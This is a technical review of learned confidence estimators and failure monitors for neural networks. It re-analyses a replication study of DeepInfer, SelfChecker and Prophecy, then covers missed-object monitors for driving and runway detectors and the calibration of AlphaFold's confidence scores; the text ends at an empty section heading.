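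Pinconschi and colleagues reproduced DeepInfer's published results for the eight house-price and diabetes networks but not for the other 21. For the bank networks, even the number of correct predictions differed from the published one, and they found that a script in the package had dropped a branch of the code. For the credit networks, the scripts read some values from a saved file instead of computing them. Ahmed and colleagues said they saved the values because the results varied between runs, but Pinconschi and colleagues saw no variation. They gave up on reproducing a second table of results, partly because the names of two bank networks were swapped between folders.

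Neither DeepInfer nor SelfChecker ran on the other's data without changes. DeepInfer stopped with a matrix-size error on images, and it couldn't process softmax or activation functions stored as separate layers. Pinconschi and colleagues got it to work by computing its conditions at an inner layer and skipping the layers it couldn't handle. SelfChecker failed on tabular data because its density calculation had to invert a matrix that wasn't invertible. A small correction to the matrix fixed this. Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes.

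The new tabular test sets also have a weakness, which is that they may include rows the networks were trained on. Pinconschi and colleagues downloaded the original data and split it again but kept the already trained networks, and they acknowledge that they do not know which rows those networks had trained on. The choice of test data greatly affects the results. All nine credit networks were right on 198 of the 200 cases in DeepInfer's package, but on only 67 of the 100 cases in the new test set.

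### Which outcome counts as positive

Recall and F1 depend on whether "positive" means a wrong prediction or a right one. In SelfChecker's results it means a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that they did the same, but their counts of actual positives appear to be reversed. For one diabetes network, they list 119 wrong predictions, but 119 is the number it got right.

The choice of positive class can make the same tool look excellent or useless. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a recall of 1 and an F1-score of 0.89 if correct predictions are the positive class, but both scores are 0 if errors are. DeepInfer's reported recall and F1-score are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class was treated as positive.

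Pinconschi and colleagues counted errors as positive and chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as their main measure because it gives the same value under either convention:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TN is the number of right predictions that the tool accepts. MCC is 1 if the tool flags every error and nothing else, about 0 if it flags at random, and −1 if it is always wrong. In the earlier example of ten predictions, a cut-off of 0.85 flags two errors, misses one, and accepts all seven right predictions. MCC is therefore (2 × 7 − 0 × 1) / √(2 × 3 × 7 × 8) = 14 / 18.3, or 0.76. Making right predictions the positive class swaps TP with TN and FP with FN, which doesn't change MCC.

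Mixing up only TP and FP can give the wrong MCC. If someone recorded the two caught errors as false alarms, the formula would give (0 × 7 − 2 × 1) / √(2 × 1 × 9 × 8), or −0.17.

### A mix-up in the published tables

The study's tables seem to contain this mix-up. For Prophecy on CIFAR-10, they list 91 true positives, 186 false positives, 7,954 true negatives and 1,769 false negatives. A tool either catches an error or misses it, so the true positives and false negatives should add up to the classifier's 1,955 errors. They add up to 1,860, while the false positives and false negatives add up to 1,955.

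The same is true of every Prophecy and DeepInfer row, for all 30 networks. The tables also list how many predictions each tool flagged, and those counts are consistent with the other figures only if true and false positives were swapped. Prophecy flagged 277 predictions on CIFAR-10, of which 186 were errors and 91 were correct. The mix-up remains in the latest preprint, which Pinconschi and colleagues revised on 27 July 2024. They have published the tools' outputs and logs in *Artifacts and Results from the TrustDNN Replication Package for ISSTA2024 submission* (2024), so others can check this reading.

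The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results with the two columns swapped. The corrected figures were recalculated from the published counts and do not appear in the study.

| Tool | Errors caught, corrected (%) | False alarms, corrected (%) | MCC, published | MCC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 63.6 | 2.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer | 76.3 | 48.9 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
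| Prophecy, balanced training data | 72.8 | 18.8 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

SelfChecker's row adds up correctly and is unchanged. The corrected counts show that SelfChecker did far better than DeepInfer on this network, whereas Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that the two did equally well. DeepInfer raised an alarm on more than half of the images, and nearly three in four of those alarms were false.

On tabular data, the published averages are 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy, and the study ranks DeepInfer first. After the correction, DeepInfer's average falls to about −0.05, which is no better than chance, and Prophecy's to about 0.21. Prophecy's two negative results, both on diabetes networks, rise to 0.22 and 0.31.

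DeepInfer's scores looked high because the mix-up turns MCC into a measure of the classifier's accuracy. With the columns exchanged, a tool that flagged half of all predictions at random would get an MCC of about 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's accuracy. For the nine credit networks, which are right 67% of the time, this formula gives 0.34, the same as the average of DeepInfer's published scores for them. For the CIFAR-10 network, it gives 0.61, and the published score is 0.63.

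Swapping the columns does not fix SelfChecker's tabular results. Its true positives and false negatives add up to 538 for each of the twelve bank networks, although ten of those networks made only 189 to 212 errors. 16 of its 29 tabular rows disagree with the study's own error counts. The modified code may have treated every network as if it always predicted the same class, in which case 538 would be the number of customers in the other class. Whatever the cause, these rows don't measure how well SelfChecker finds errors, so the study can't support a ranking of the three tools on tabular data.

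The CIFAR-10 ranking is sounder, but it covers a single network that came from SelfChecker's own package. DeepInfer ran there only in modified form.

### Prophecy and balanced training data

Prophecy learns a decision tree over the neuron values in each layer it uses. In image classifiers, it uses only the dense layers near the output. Pinconschi and colleagues trained each tree on the layer's activations for a set of labelled examples, along with whether the classifier was right on each. The tree splits the examples by one neuron after another to produce rules such as "if neuron 12 is above 0.4 and neuron 30 is below 1.1, the prediction is wrong". A new input follows one path through each tree, and Prophecy takes the majority verdict across layers. A tie gives the verdict "uncertain", which the study counts as an alarm.

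Prophecy's trees learned from the images the classifier was trained on, where it made few errors, and on CIFAR-10 Prophecy flagged fewer than 3% of the test images. Pinconschi and colleagues then trained Prophecy on a balanced set of right and wrong predictions. In the published results, this raised the MCC from 0.06 to 0.50. The corrected gain, from 0.20 to 0.47, is smaller but still clear. The number of errors caught rose from 186 to 1,423, and false alarms rose from 91 to 1,511.

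These figures do not show that the trees became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A single ranking of the predictions could produce both results, with a strict cut-off catching 9.5% of the errors at a 1.1% false alarm rate and a looser one catching 72.8% at 18.8%. Training on balanced data makes a tree more likely to output "wrong", which has the same effect as loosening the cut-off, as with the steep slope loss. Comparing the two versions at the same false alarm rate would separate the effects, but the study reports only one operating point for each.

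The corrected tabular results may not be further evidence for balancing, even though Prophecy scores highest on three networks that are wrong about half the time, where its training data probably contained plenty of errors. It scores 0.61 on one house-price network, and 0.44 and 0.41 on two bank networks. The error counts suggest that each of these networks gives the same answer for every case. If so, every case of the other class is an error, and Prophecy only had to learn the ordinary classification task that the network had failed to learn.

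## Failure monitors for object detectors in automated driving

The estimators described so far score existing predictions. An object detector, which draws labelled boxes around road users in a camera image or laser scan, can fail by drawing no box around one of them. If it misses a pedestrian behind a parked van, that pedestrian has no predicted class or confidence score, and the scores of the other boxes may all be high.

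A monitor for missed objects therefore has to assess something other than a prediction. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, distinguishes monitors that assess a whole frame (one image or scan) from monitors that look for individual missed objects. An object-level monitor needs a training set of missed objects and works much like a second detector, which adds computation. A frame-level monitor is simpler but only warns that something in the frame may be wrong. The car can respond by handing control back to the driver or starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

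### Layer Feature Attention

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built a frame-level monitor called Layer Feature Attention. Like SelfChecker, it reads the hidden layers of a frozen network, but it learns how much weight to give each one. It works as follows:

1. The detector's backbone, the part that computes image features, has four stages. The monitor averages each feature over the whole image, which leaves four lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.
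2. A learned projection converts the four lists to the same length.
3. A small transformer block combines them into one summary vector. Its attention weights add up to 1 and determine how much the summary draws on each stage.
4. Two further layers turn the summary into a score for "error" or "no error".

A frame gets the label "error" if at least one vehicle or person in it has no matching detection, so one missed cyclist gives the same label as ten missed cars. A detection matches if it has the right class and its box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the object's true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Keser and Knoll train the detector on one part of the data, train the monitor on a second part, and test both on a third. The monitor's training labels therefore record errors on images the detector was not trained on,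 which avoids the main problem with ConfidNet's labels.

The experiments used KITTI, with 7,481 labelled street images, and BDD100K, with 100,000 images from more varied conditions. They compared LFA with monitors that use only the detector's confidence scores or only its last backbone layer, on two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN. AUROC here measures how well a monitor ranks error frames above error-free ones. All values are percentages.

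| Dataset and detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Error frames missed, last layer | Error frames missed, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 85.4 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 73.5 | 79.3 | 84.2 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 79.8 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 33.3 | 13.2 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row and also beats a fourth monitor that suppresses weak activations in the last layer. On BDD100K, though, it leads the plain confidence scores by only 0.7 and 1.6 points, and Keser and Knoll do not report how much results vary between training runs.

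The low miss rate in the last row also comes with false alarms that the table does not show. With an AUROC of 71.6%, a monitor can catch 97% of the error frames only if it also flags at least 26% of the error-free frames. If its trade-off between catches and false alarms follows the usual smooth curve, it flags more than 50% of the error-free frames.

The first row is puzzling because LFA ranks frames best but misses over three times as many errors as the last-layer monitor. Keser and Knoll explain that error frames are rare because DETR is so accurate on KITTI. But the published miss rates and F1-scores fit a test set in which about 1,362 of roughly 1,496 frames (91%) belong to the positive class. If the positives are error frames, DETR missed something in almost every image, which would contradict that explanation. If error frames were rare, the positives must be the frames without errors,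 and the "missed" columns in this row show false alarms. In that case LFA missed about 18 of 134 error frames and the last-layer monitor about 49, which would make LFA the safer monitor.

The other KITTI row is consistent with about 528 error frames, or 35%. There, Keser and Knoll replaced the learned attention weights with a plain average of the four stages. AUROC fell from 84.2% to 82.0%, but the last layer alone scored 79.3%, so just over half of the gain over the last layer comes from reading several layers. The miss rate was 19.9% with learned attention and 27.8% without it, and on this basis they call attention essential for reducing missed errors. The same counts imply that attention caught about 42 more error frames but also raised about 78 more false alarms. A lower cut-off on the plain average might have had a similar effect.

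None of these experiments tests a monitor on a dataset it was not trained on. Keser and Knoll take the BDD100K results to confirm that the method generalises beyond KITTI, but they trained a separate monitor for each dataset. The attention weights give reason to doubt that a trained monitor would transfer. For Faster R-CNN, the KITTI monitor gave half of its attention weight to the second stage, while the BDD100K monitor gave two thirds to the third stage.

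### Predicting missed people

Missing a distant parked car matters less than missing a nearby pedestrian. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore trains a monitor, KGFP, to predict only whether the detector has missed a person. KGFP compares the features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabeled images.

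KGFP merges YOLOv8's features for small, medium and large objects and combines them with DINO's summary of the image. Two small networks then convert the merged features and the DINO summary each into a vector of 64 numbers. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training pushes the vectors together for images in which YOLOv8 found everyone and apart for images in which it missed someone.

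Zimmermann and colleagues chose this yes-or-no target over predicting the detector's loss. A predicted loss gives a graded estimate of risk, but they consider it a proxy for the event that matters, a missed person. For example, a frame with 20 well-placed boxes and one missed pedestrian can have a lower average loss than a frame with badly drawn boxes around every pedestrian. Training directly on missed people also lets the monitor learn features specific to that failure. However, they did not test KGFP against a loss predictor, and they acknowledge that the label may be too coarse, since one missed person gets the same label as a missed crowd.

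The main measure is person recall, the share of people YOLOv8 detects in the images that the monitor accepts. Zimmermann and colleagues set the cut-off so that the monitor rejected 5% of the validation images in which YOLOv8 found every person. They tested the monitor on COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and on COCO-O, which contains six unfamiliar kinds of image. The table compares KGFP with a nearest-neighbour monitor, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of training images, and with a classifier that learns from DINO's features alone. All values are percentages.

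| Test images | YOLOv8, no monitor | Nearest neighbour | DINO classifier | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 84.5 |
| COCO-O, bad weather | 66.1 | 68.3 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| COCO-O, sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 29.5 |
| COCO-O, tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| COCO-O, average of six | 29.1 | 32.8 | 30.0 | 34.2 |

KGFP is far ahead on ordinary photographs, with an AUROC of 92.9%, but its lead over the nearest-neighbour monitor shrinks to 1.4 points on unfamiliar images. The paper claims in its conclusion that person recall is 85% on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts the 34.2% average it reports.

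KGFP accepted many unfamiliar images that should have triggered a warning. In the tattoo images it accepted, YOLOv8 had missed 88% of the people. This happened even though Zimmermann and colleagues designed KGFP partly on the expectation that meaningless features would trigger a warning by default, because two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular.

The comparison omits three baselines that would help explain the result on COCO. The first is YOLOv8's own confidence. The second is a supervised monitor that uses only YOLOv8's features, which would show how much DINO contributes. The third is the number of people detected. YOLOv8 is more likely to miss someone in a crowded image, so a monitor could score well partly by recognising crowds.

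The safety labels may also be too favourable, because KGFP learned from images that YOLOv8 had also been trained on. The cut-off was set on images of the same kind, so the false-alarm rate could exceed 5% in use. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images the monitor rejects, which matters because the monitor would be impractical if it made the car stop for every crowd.

### How the error label shapes the monitor

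Earlier frame-level monitors used a quality threshold instead of counting any miss as an error. The Warwick review describes several that estimate mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes. Suppose a frame contains ten cars and four pedestrians, and the detector misses one pedestrian but makes no other errors. Average precision is 1 for cars and about 0.75 for pedestrians, so the mAP is about 0.88. The frame counts as good with a threshold of 0.5 but as an error with a threshold of 0.9. Keser and Knoll dropped mAP labels because the averaging can hide a missed object.

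If a frame is labelled an error whenever the detector misses any object, the label depends on how many objects the frame contains. A detector that misses each object independently with a probability of 5% makes an error in 10% of frames with two objects, 40% of frames with ten and 64% of frames with twenty. The same detector would produce mostly "no error" labels on a country road and mostly "error" labels in a city centre. A monitor trained in one place learns the wrong base rate for the other, and it may learn to count objects instead of recognising the conditions that cause misses.

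In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored CenterPoint, a detector for laser scans, on the driving dataset NuScenes. A frame counted as an error if any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide had no detection within 3 metres. By this definition, which ignores misses to the side of the road, 15% of the test frames were errors. Using the detector's highest confidence score to recognise good frames gave an AUROC of only 43.6%, which is worse than chance and means that error frames tended to have higher top scores than good frames. They say the likely reason is that error frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is more likely to get a high score.

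Their own monitor uses simple statistics of the detector's hidden layers over four consecutive frames. It reached an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 68.6% when it used only one frame. When set to catch 95% of the error frames, it also flagged 75.9% of the other frames. On the test set, that means about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so 18% of alarms are correct, compared with 15% if alarms were raised at random. At NuScenes's two labelled frames per second, the car would get more than one false alarm per second. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose the monitor as one signal among several, not as an alarm by itself.

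They also varied the matching distance between 1 and 4 metres and found that AUROC rose as the criterion became stricter, while the false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed about the same. AUROC figures from monitors that define errors differently are therefore not directly comparable.

The label also depends on the detector's settings. TRIM counts detections with confidence above 0.1, while KGFP requires 0.5. If an engineer raises the cut-off to suppress spurious boxes, the detector misses more objects and some of the monitor's training labels become wrong, even though neither network has changed.

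### Tests across datasets and in a closed loop

A monitor can overfit to one detector, one dataset and one error definition, so the most informative test is to run it on another dataset without retraining. A closed-loop test goes further by letting the alarms change what the vehicle does, which changes what its sensors record next. This would show whether warnings come early enough to help and whether false alarms create new dangers, such as sudden braking.

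Published reviews do not show how often researchers run either kind of test. The table in the 2025 survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists 16 monitoring methods and their datasets, but not whether each monitor was trained on one dataset and tested on another, or whether it controlled anything. Only one method targets missed objects, and most of the others look for unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. The survey's stated scope excludes monitors that need training data, which rules out many learned estimators, although a few appear in the table.

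The Warwick review by Yatbaz and colleagues identifies problems that make existing results hard to compare. The field has no common benchmark for monitoring object detectors, published results may be difficult to reproduce, and researchers rely on ordinary classification metrics because safety-specific ones are lacking. Few papers mention how much computation a monitor needs, although a car has limited time and computing power.

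Of the three monitors from 2026, only KGFP was tested on images from another dataset without retraining, and those were sketches, tattoos and other pictures unrelated to driving. All three experiments used recorded images or scans, and no vehicle responded to the alarms.

### Three monitors around a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors as parts of a larger system. Their detector finds the runway in images taken during landing, and three monitors check each image in turn:

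- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for which the system was designed, known as its operational design domain.
- The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images.
- The third runs after the detector and checks whether the logits of each detected box fall within the ranges seen for correct detections.

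Only the third monitor learns from the detector's successes, and it is the closest of the three to a confidence estimator. It reads the logits of detected boxes, so it has no input if the detector finds no runway.

Dario and colleagues split the training and validation data by runway, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would leak information. They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately, or added a false box. The table gives each result as a percentage of all test images. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows how many wrong images the system would reject if it discarded the same number of images at random.

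| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Detector logits | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together reject almost half of the wrong images, and that their individual gains nearly add up. This is less impressive given that the first two monitors are only slightly better than chance at finding errors, and that the gains from random rejection would also nearly add up. The full system lowers the error rate among accepted images from 20.2% to 17.7%. The logit monitor alone lowers it to 18.1% and rejects far fewer correct images than the full system.

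The first two monitors have another purpose, which is to keep the detector from operating in conditions it was not designed for. A second experiment, with artificially degraded images, shows why that can matter. With moderate noise, the detector was wrong on 60% of images. The image-statistics monitor, a simple check of the image, served its purpose by rejecting every image, including those the detector got right. The logit monitor, which had learned from the detector's behaviour, rejected 18% of images but caught only 3.7 of the 60 percentage points of errors, when random rejection would have caught about 11.

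Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system. They evaluate each image separately, so their experiment does not test what happens when a rejected image interrupts an actual approach.

### Standards and use in service

Standards bodies and regulators have begun to address run-time monitoring. According to Keser and Knoll, both the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, explicitly call for it in safety-critical AI systems. For aviation, Dario and colleagues cite guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which recommends that training data represent the operational design domain, defined as the conditions in which an AI component is meant to work. They also report that EASA stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. Neither paper mentions a minimum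 share of errors that a monitor must catch or a maximum false-alarm rate.

A system can therefore meet a requirement to have a monitor even if that monitor works poorly. For example, a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could satisfy the requirement but miss errors on familiar ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found this weakness in the methods they compared with KGFP. On ordinary COCO photographs, three such methods separated safe images from unsafe ones with an AUROC of only 52% to 54%.

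The results above all come from recorded or synthetic scenes, so they do not show how these monitors perform in vehicles or aircraft in service. The Warwick review cites two fatal crashes to explain why monitors are needed. In 2018, an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian with a bicycle after failing to detect and track her correctly. In the other crash, Tesla's Autopilot briefly failed to detect lane markings, and the car's owner died. Neither crash shows whether a learned monitor would have raised an alarm in time.

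## AlphaFold's confidence score checked against later experiments

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape and attaches a learned confidence score to each part of the prediction. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions, and biologists use the scores to decide which parts to rely on. Laboratories continue to determine protein structures by experiment, so anyone can check the scores against structures that were not available when AlphaFold was trained.

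A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once linked, that folds into a particular shape. Long chains often fold into several compact units, called domains. AlphaFold is a network that predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of residues and related sequences. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it on experimental structures released by 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive.

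### What pLDDT estimates

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is a predicted value of the local distance difference test (lDDT), which measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* defines lDDT using all pairs of atoms that lie within a set radius of each other in the experimental structure, usually 15 ångströms (Å) for proteins. The score is the average of four shares, which are the shares of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

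AlphaFold applies this test to each residue's central carbon atom, Cα, and scores each residue separately. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours within the radius, and 8 of the predicted distances are correct to within 0.5 Å, 13 to within 1 Å, 17 to within 2 Å and 19 to within 4 Å. The shares are 40%, 65%, 85% and 95%, which average to an lDDT of about 71 out of 100 for that residue.

A small network estimates each residue's lDDT without the experimental structure. It takes AlphaFold's final activations for the residue as input and predicts which of several intervals the lDDT falls in. In training, Jumper and colleagues find the correct interval by comparing AlphaFold's current prediction with the known structure. They minimise the loss for this output together with the losses for the predicted structure.

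The estimator therefore learns from the task model's own training data, as ConfidNet does. This may do less harm here because lDDT scores each residue, so even a mostly correct prediction provides varied labels. Jumper and colleagues also crop chains at random and leave out some related sequences, which keeps the training examples difficult.

Jumper and colleagues checked the score on 10,795 chains released after the training cut-off. The best straight-line fit was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had an average lDDT of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains. They removed near-duplicates from the test set but kept proteins related to those in the training data, so the structures were new but the proteins were not all unfamiliar. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the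 human proteome* also reports good calibration for single residues, based on about 2.8 million residues from recent chains.

Users usually read pLDDT in four bands: very high (90 and above), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). Crystallographers also use the score in calculations. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, both major crystallography software suites can convert pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position.

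### Errors among the most confident residues

X-ray crystallography produces a map of electron density. Scientists fit a model of the atoms to this map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank. Some researchers had argued that where an AlphaFold prediction differs from the deposited model, the deposited model may be wrong. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing predictions with 102 density maps that they computed without using the deposited models.

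The deposited models had a mean correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues had used AlphaFold predictions as starting points for the maps, so any resulting bias would have favoured AlphaFold.

They also laid each prediction over the deposited model and measured the distances between matching Cα atoms. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, where neighbouring molecules press on the protein in different places.

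| pLDDT | Share of residues (%) | Median error (Å) | Errors over 2 Å (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 80–90 | 10 | 1.1 | 22 |
| 70–80 | 2 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Below 70 | 2 | 3.5 | 77 |
| Two crystal forms | – | 0.3 | 5 |

Large errors are more common in each lower band, so the score ranks residues usefully. But most residues are in the top band, and the table implies that this band also contains about two thirds of all errors over 2 Å. Checking only low-scoring residues would therefore miss most of the large errors in this sample.

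pLDDT can be well calibrated despite the 10% error rate, because it estimates whether distances between nearby atoms are right, while the table reports errors in position after the whole predicted chain is superimposed on the deposited model. If a hinge between two domains is off by 10 degrees, atoms 40 Å from the hinge move by about 7 Å. Most distances inside the moved domain are still correct, so a high pLDDT can be right for residues that the table counts as large errors.

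To see how much such distortions matter, Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction towards the deposited model. In a larger set of 215 structures, this reduced the median deviation of a chain from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The same correction reduced the median deviation between pairs of crystal forms from 0.6 to 0.4 Å. Much of the predictions' extra error therefore came from bending and misplaced domains. But the bent predictions still had a mean map correlation of only 0.67, which indicates that local errors remained.

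Some of those errors are in the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another. Terwilliger and colleagues attached AlphaFold's side chains to the backbone of the deposited model, so that misplaced domains could not affect the result. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the density map. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The rate of incompatible side chains was also 7% for residues that the original publications mentioned by name, which often matter for the protein's function. Since pLDDT is trained only on Cα distances, it does not directly measure side-chain accuracy.

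The sample has a larger share of high-confidence residues than is typical of AlphaFold predictions: 86% have a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across the predicted structures of all human proteins. Error rates for the lower bands are less certain because those bands contain few residues. Terwilliger and colleagues kept only the 102 of 215 structures for which their method gave a high-quality map. Because that method starts from an AlphaFold prediction, this selection probably favoured proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

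### How AlphaFold 3 trains its confidence outputs

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of complexes, in which proteins bind to each other, to DNA or RNA, or to small molecules called ligands, including many drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes noise over many steps. This complicates confidence training, because the model is trained on single steps and never produces a finished structure to score during training.

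Abramson and colleagues solved this by running a short version of the whole process during training, with fewer and larger steps. They compare the resulting structure with the experimental one and train the confidence outputs to predict the errors:

- pLDDT, now given for each atom, estimates local accuracy.
- Predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates how far one part of the complex would be from its true position if another part were aligned with the experimental structure.
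- Predicted distance error (PDE) estimates the error in the distance between two parts.

PAE can reveal a badly placed domain or protein that pLDDT would miss. A related score, ipTM, expresses the model's confidence in how two chains fit together as a number between 0 and 1. AlphaFold 3 uses it to rank alternative predictions of the same complex.

Abramson and colleagues report that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy on complexes released between May 2022 and January 2023. For this analysis, they did not remove complexes similar to the training data. During training, they had seen some of the model's abilities peak and then decline, which they attribute to overfitting on the types of complex with few examples. In response, they changed how often the model saw each type and stopped training early.

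Ranking by confidence works well for antibodies bound to their targets. The top-ranked prediction kept improving as Abramson and colleagues generated more candidates, up to 1,000 random starts, so ipTM must be better than chance at picking good ones. They did not see as large an improvement for other kinds of complex.

### Sorting ligands by similarity to the training data

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models work on unfamiliar complexes. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the models' training cut-off of 30 September 2021. For each complex, they searched the training data for the most similar one. They scored similarity by multiplying how much of the binding pocket the two complexes share by how closely their ligands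 overlap in shape and chemical features. A complex that shares 80% of its pocket and has a ligand overlap of 50% scores 40 out of 100. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the protein were accurate.

All four models did markedly better on complexes that resembled their training data, and two comparisons suggest that the models rely on memorized examples. First, Škrinjar and colleagues used a physics-based program to fit each ligand back into its own experimental protein structure. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. Second, the researchers copied the ligand's placement from the most similar training complex into a model of the new protein. For familiar complexes, this method came close to AlphaFold 3 when judged by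 ligand position alone.

The results depend on how similarity to the training data is measured. *SigmaDock* (2025) points out that AlphaFold 3's published results, grouped by protein sequence similarity, show accuracy falling as similarity rises, and that the group results do not match the published average. Sequence similarity also does not account for the ligand. In Runs N' Poses, even complexes with a combined similarity of only 30 to 40 shared an average of more than 60% of their protein sequence with the closest training example. For many of them, the unfamiliar part was how the ligand sat in the pocket.

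Boltz-2, a newer model trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, did not clearly improve on unfamiliar complexes, though more of the complexes in its test set were familiar. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also found that such models generally outperform older methods but struggle with new binding poses.

A 2026 test on a single enzyme gave more encouraging results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that co-folding models can accurately place ligands unlike those they were trained on. AlphaFold 3 put the ligand's centre within 2.5 Å of its correct position in 92% of 489 structures, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. That threshold tests only whether the ligand is in the right area, since a correctly centred ligand can still point the wrong way. The study covers only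 one protein, so it does not conflict with poor results on unfamiliar pockets elsewhere.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Lower accuracy on unfamiliar complexes would be less of a problem if confidence fell with it. Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether ipTM could separate correct from incorrect predictions at different levels of similarity to the training data. They chose the best cut-off for each model and applied it to 250 correct and 250 incorrect predictions per level. The cut-off classified 70% to 90% of predictions correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other three models, compared with 50% for guessing. Classification accuracy did not depend on similarity to the training data.

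This is better than a score that stops working on unfamiliar complexes, but the same cut-off is still not equally safe everywhere. Suppose a cut-off accepts 75% of correct predictions and 25% of incorrect ones. If 80% of a model's predictions are correct, 92% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 20% are correct, as might happen with unfamiliar complexes, 43% of those accepted will be correct. This effect does not appear in the balanced samples because half the predictions in them are correct at every level. The samples also cannot show whether ipTM falls for unfamiliar complexes, because a general fall would lead to more correct and incorrect predictions being rejected and could leave the overall classification accuracy unchanged.

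Cut-offs do not carry over between models either. The best ipTM cut-off was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a score of 0.90 would pass with Chai-1 and fail with the other three.

The models' ranking scores were less useful for choosing among predictions of the same complex. Each model produced 25 candidates per complex, and the top-ranked one was usually not much better than one picked at random. The 25 often included a better candidate, but even picking the best one by comparison with the experimental structure left accuracy much lower on unfamiliar complexes than on familiar ones. Better confidence scores could therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy.

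*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) shows three examples in which the share of correct poses falls from one to the next while the confidence score ipTM stays high. Similarity to the training data rises across the same examples, so it would not have warned of the drop in accuracy either. The paper instead proposes generating many predictions and measuring how well they agree, and in these examples agreement did fall with accuracy. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how often ipTM stays high when accuracy falls.

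### Three explanations for a confident error

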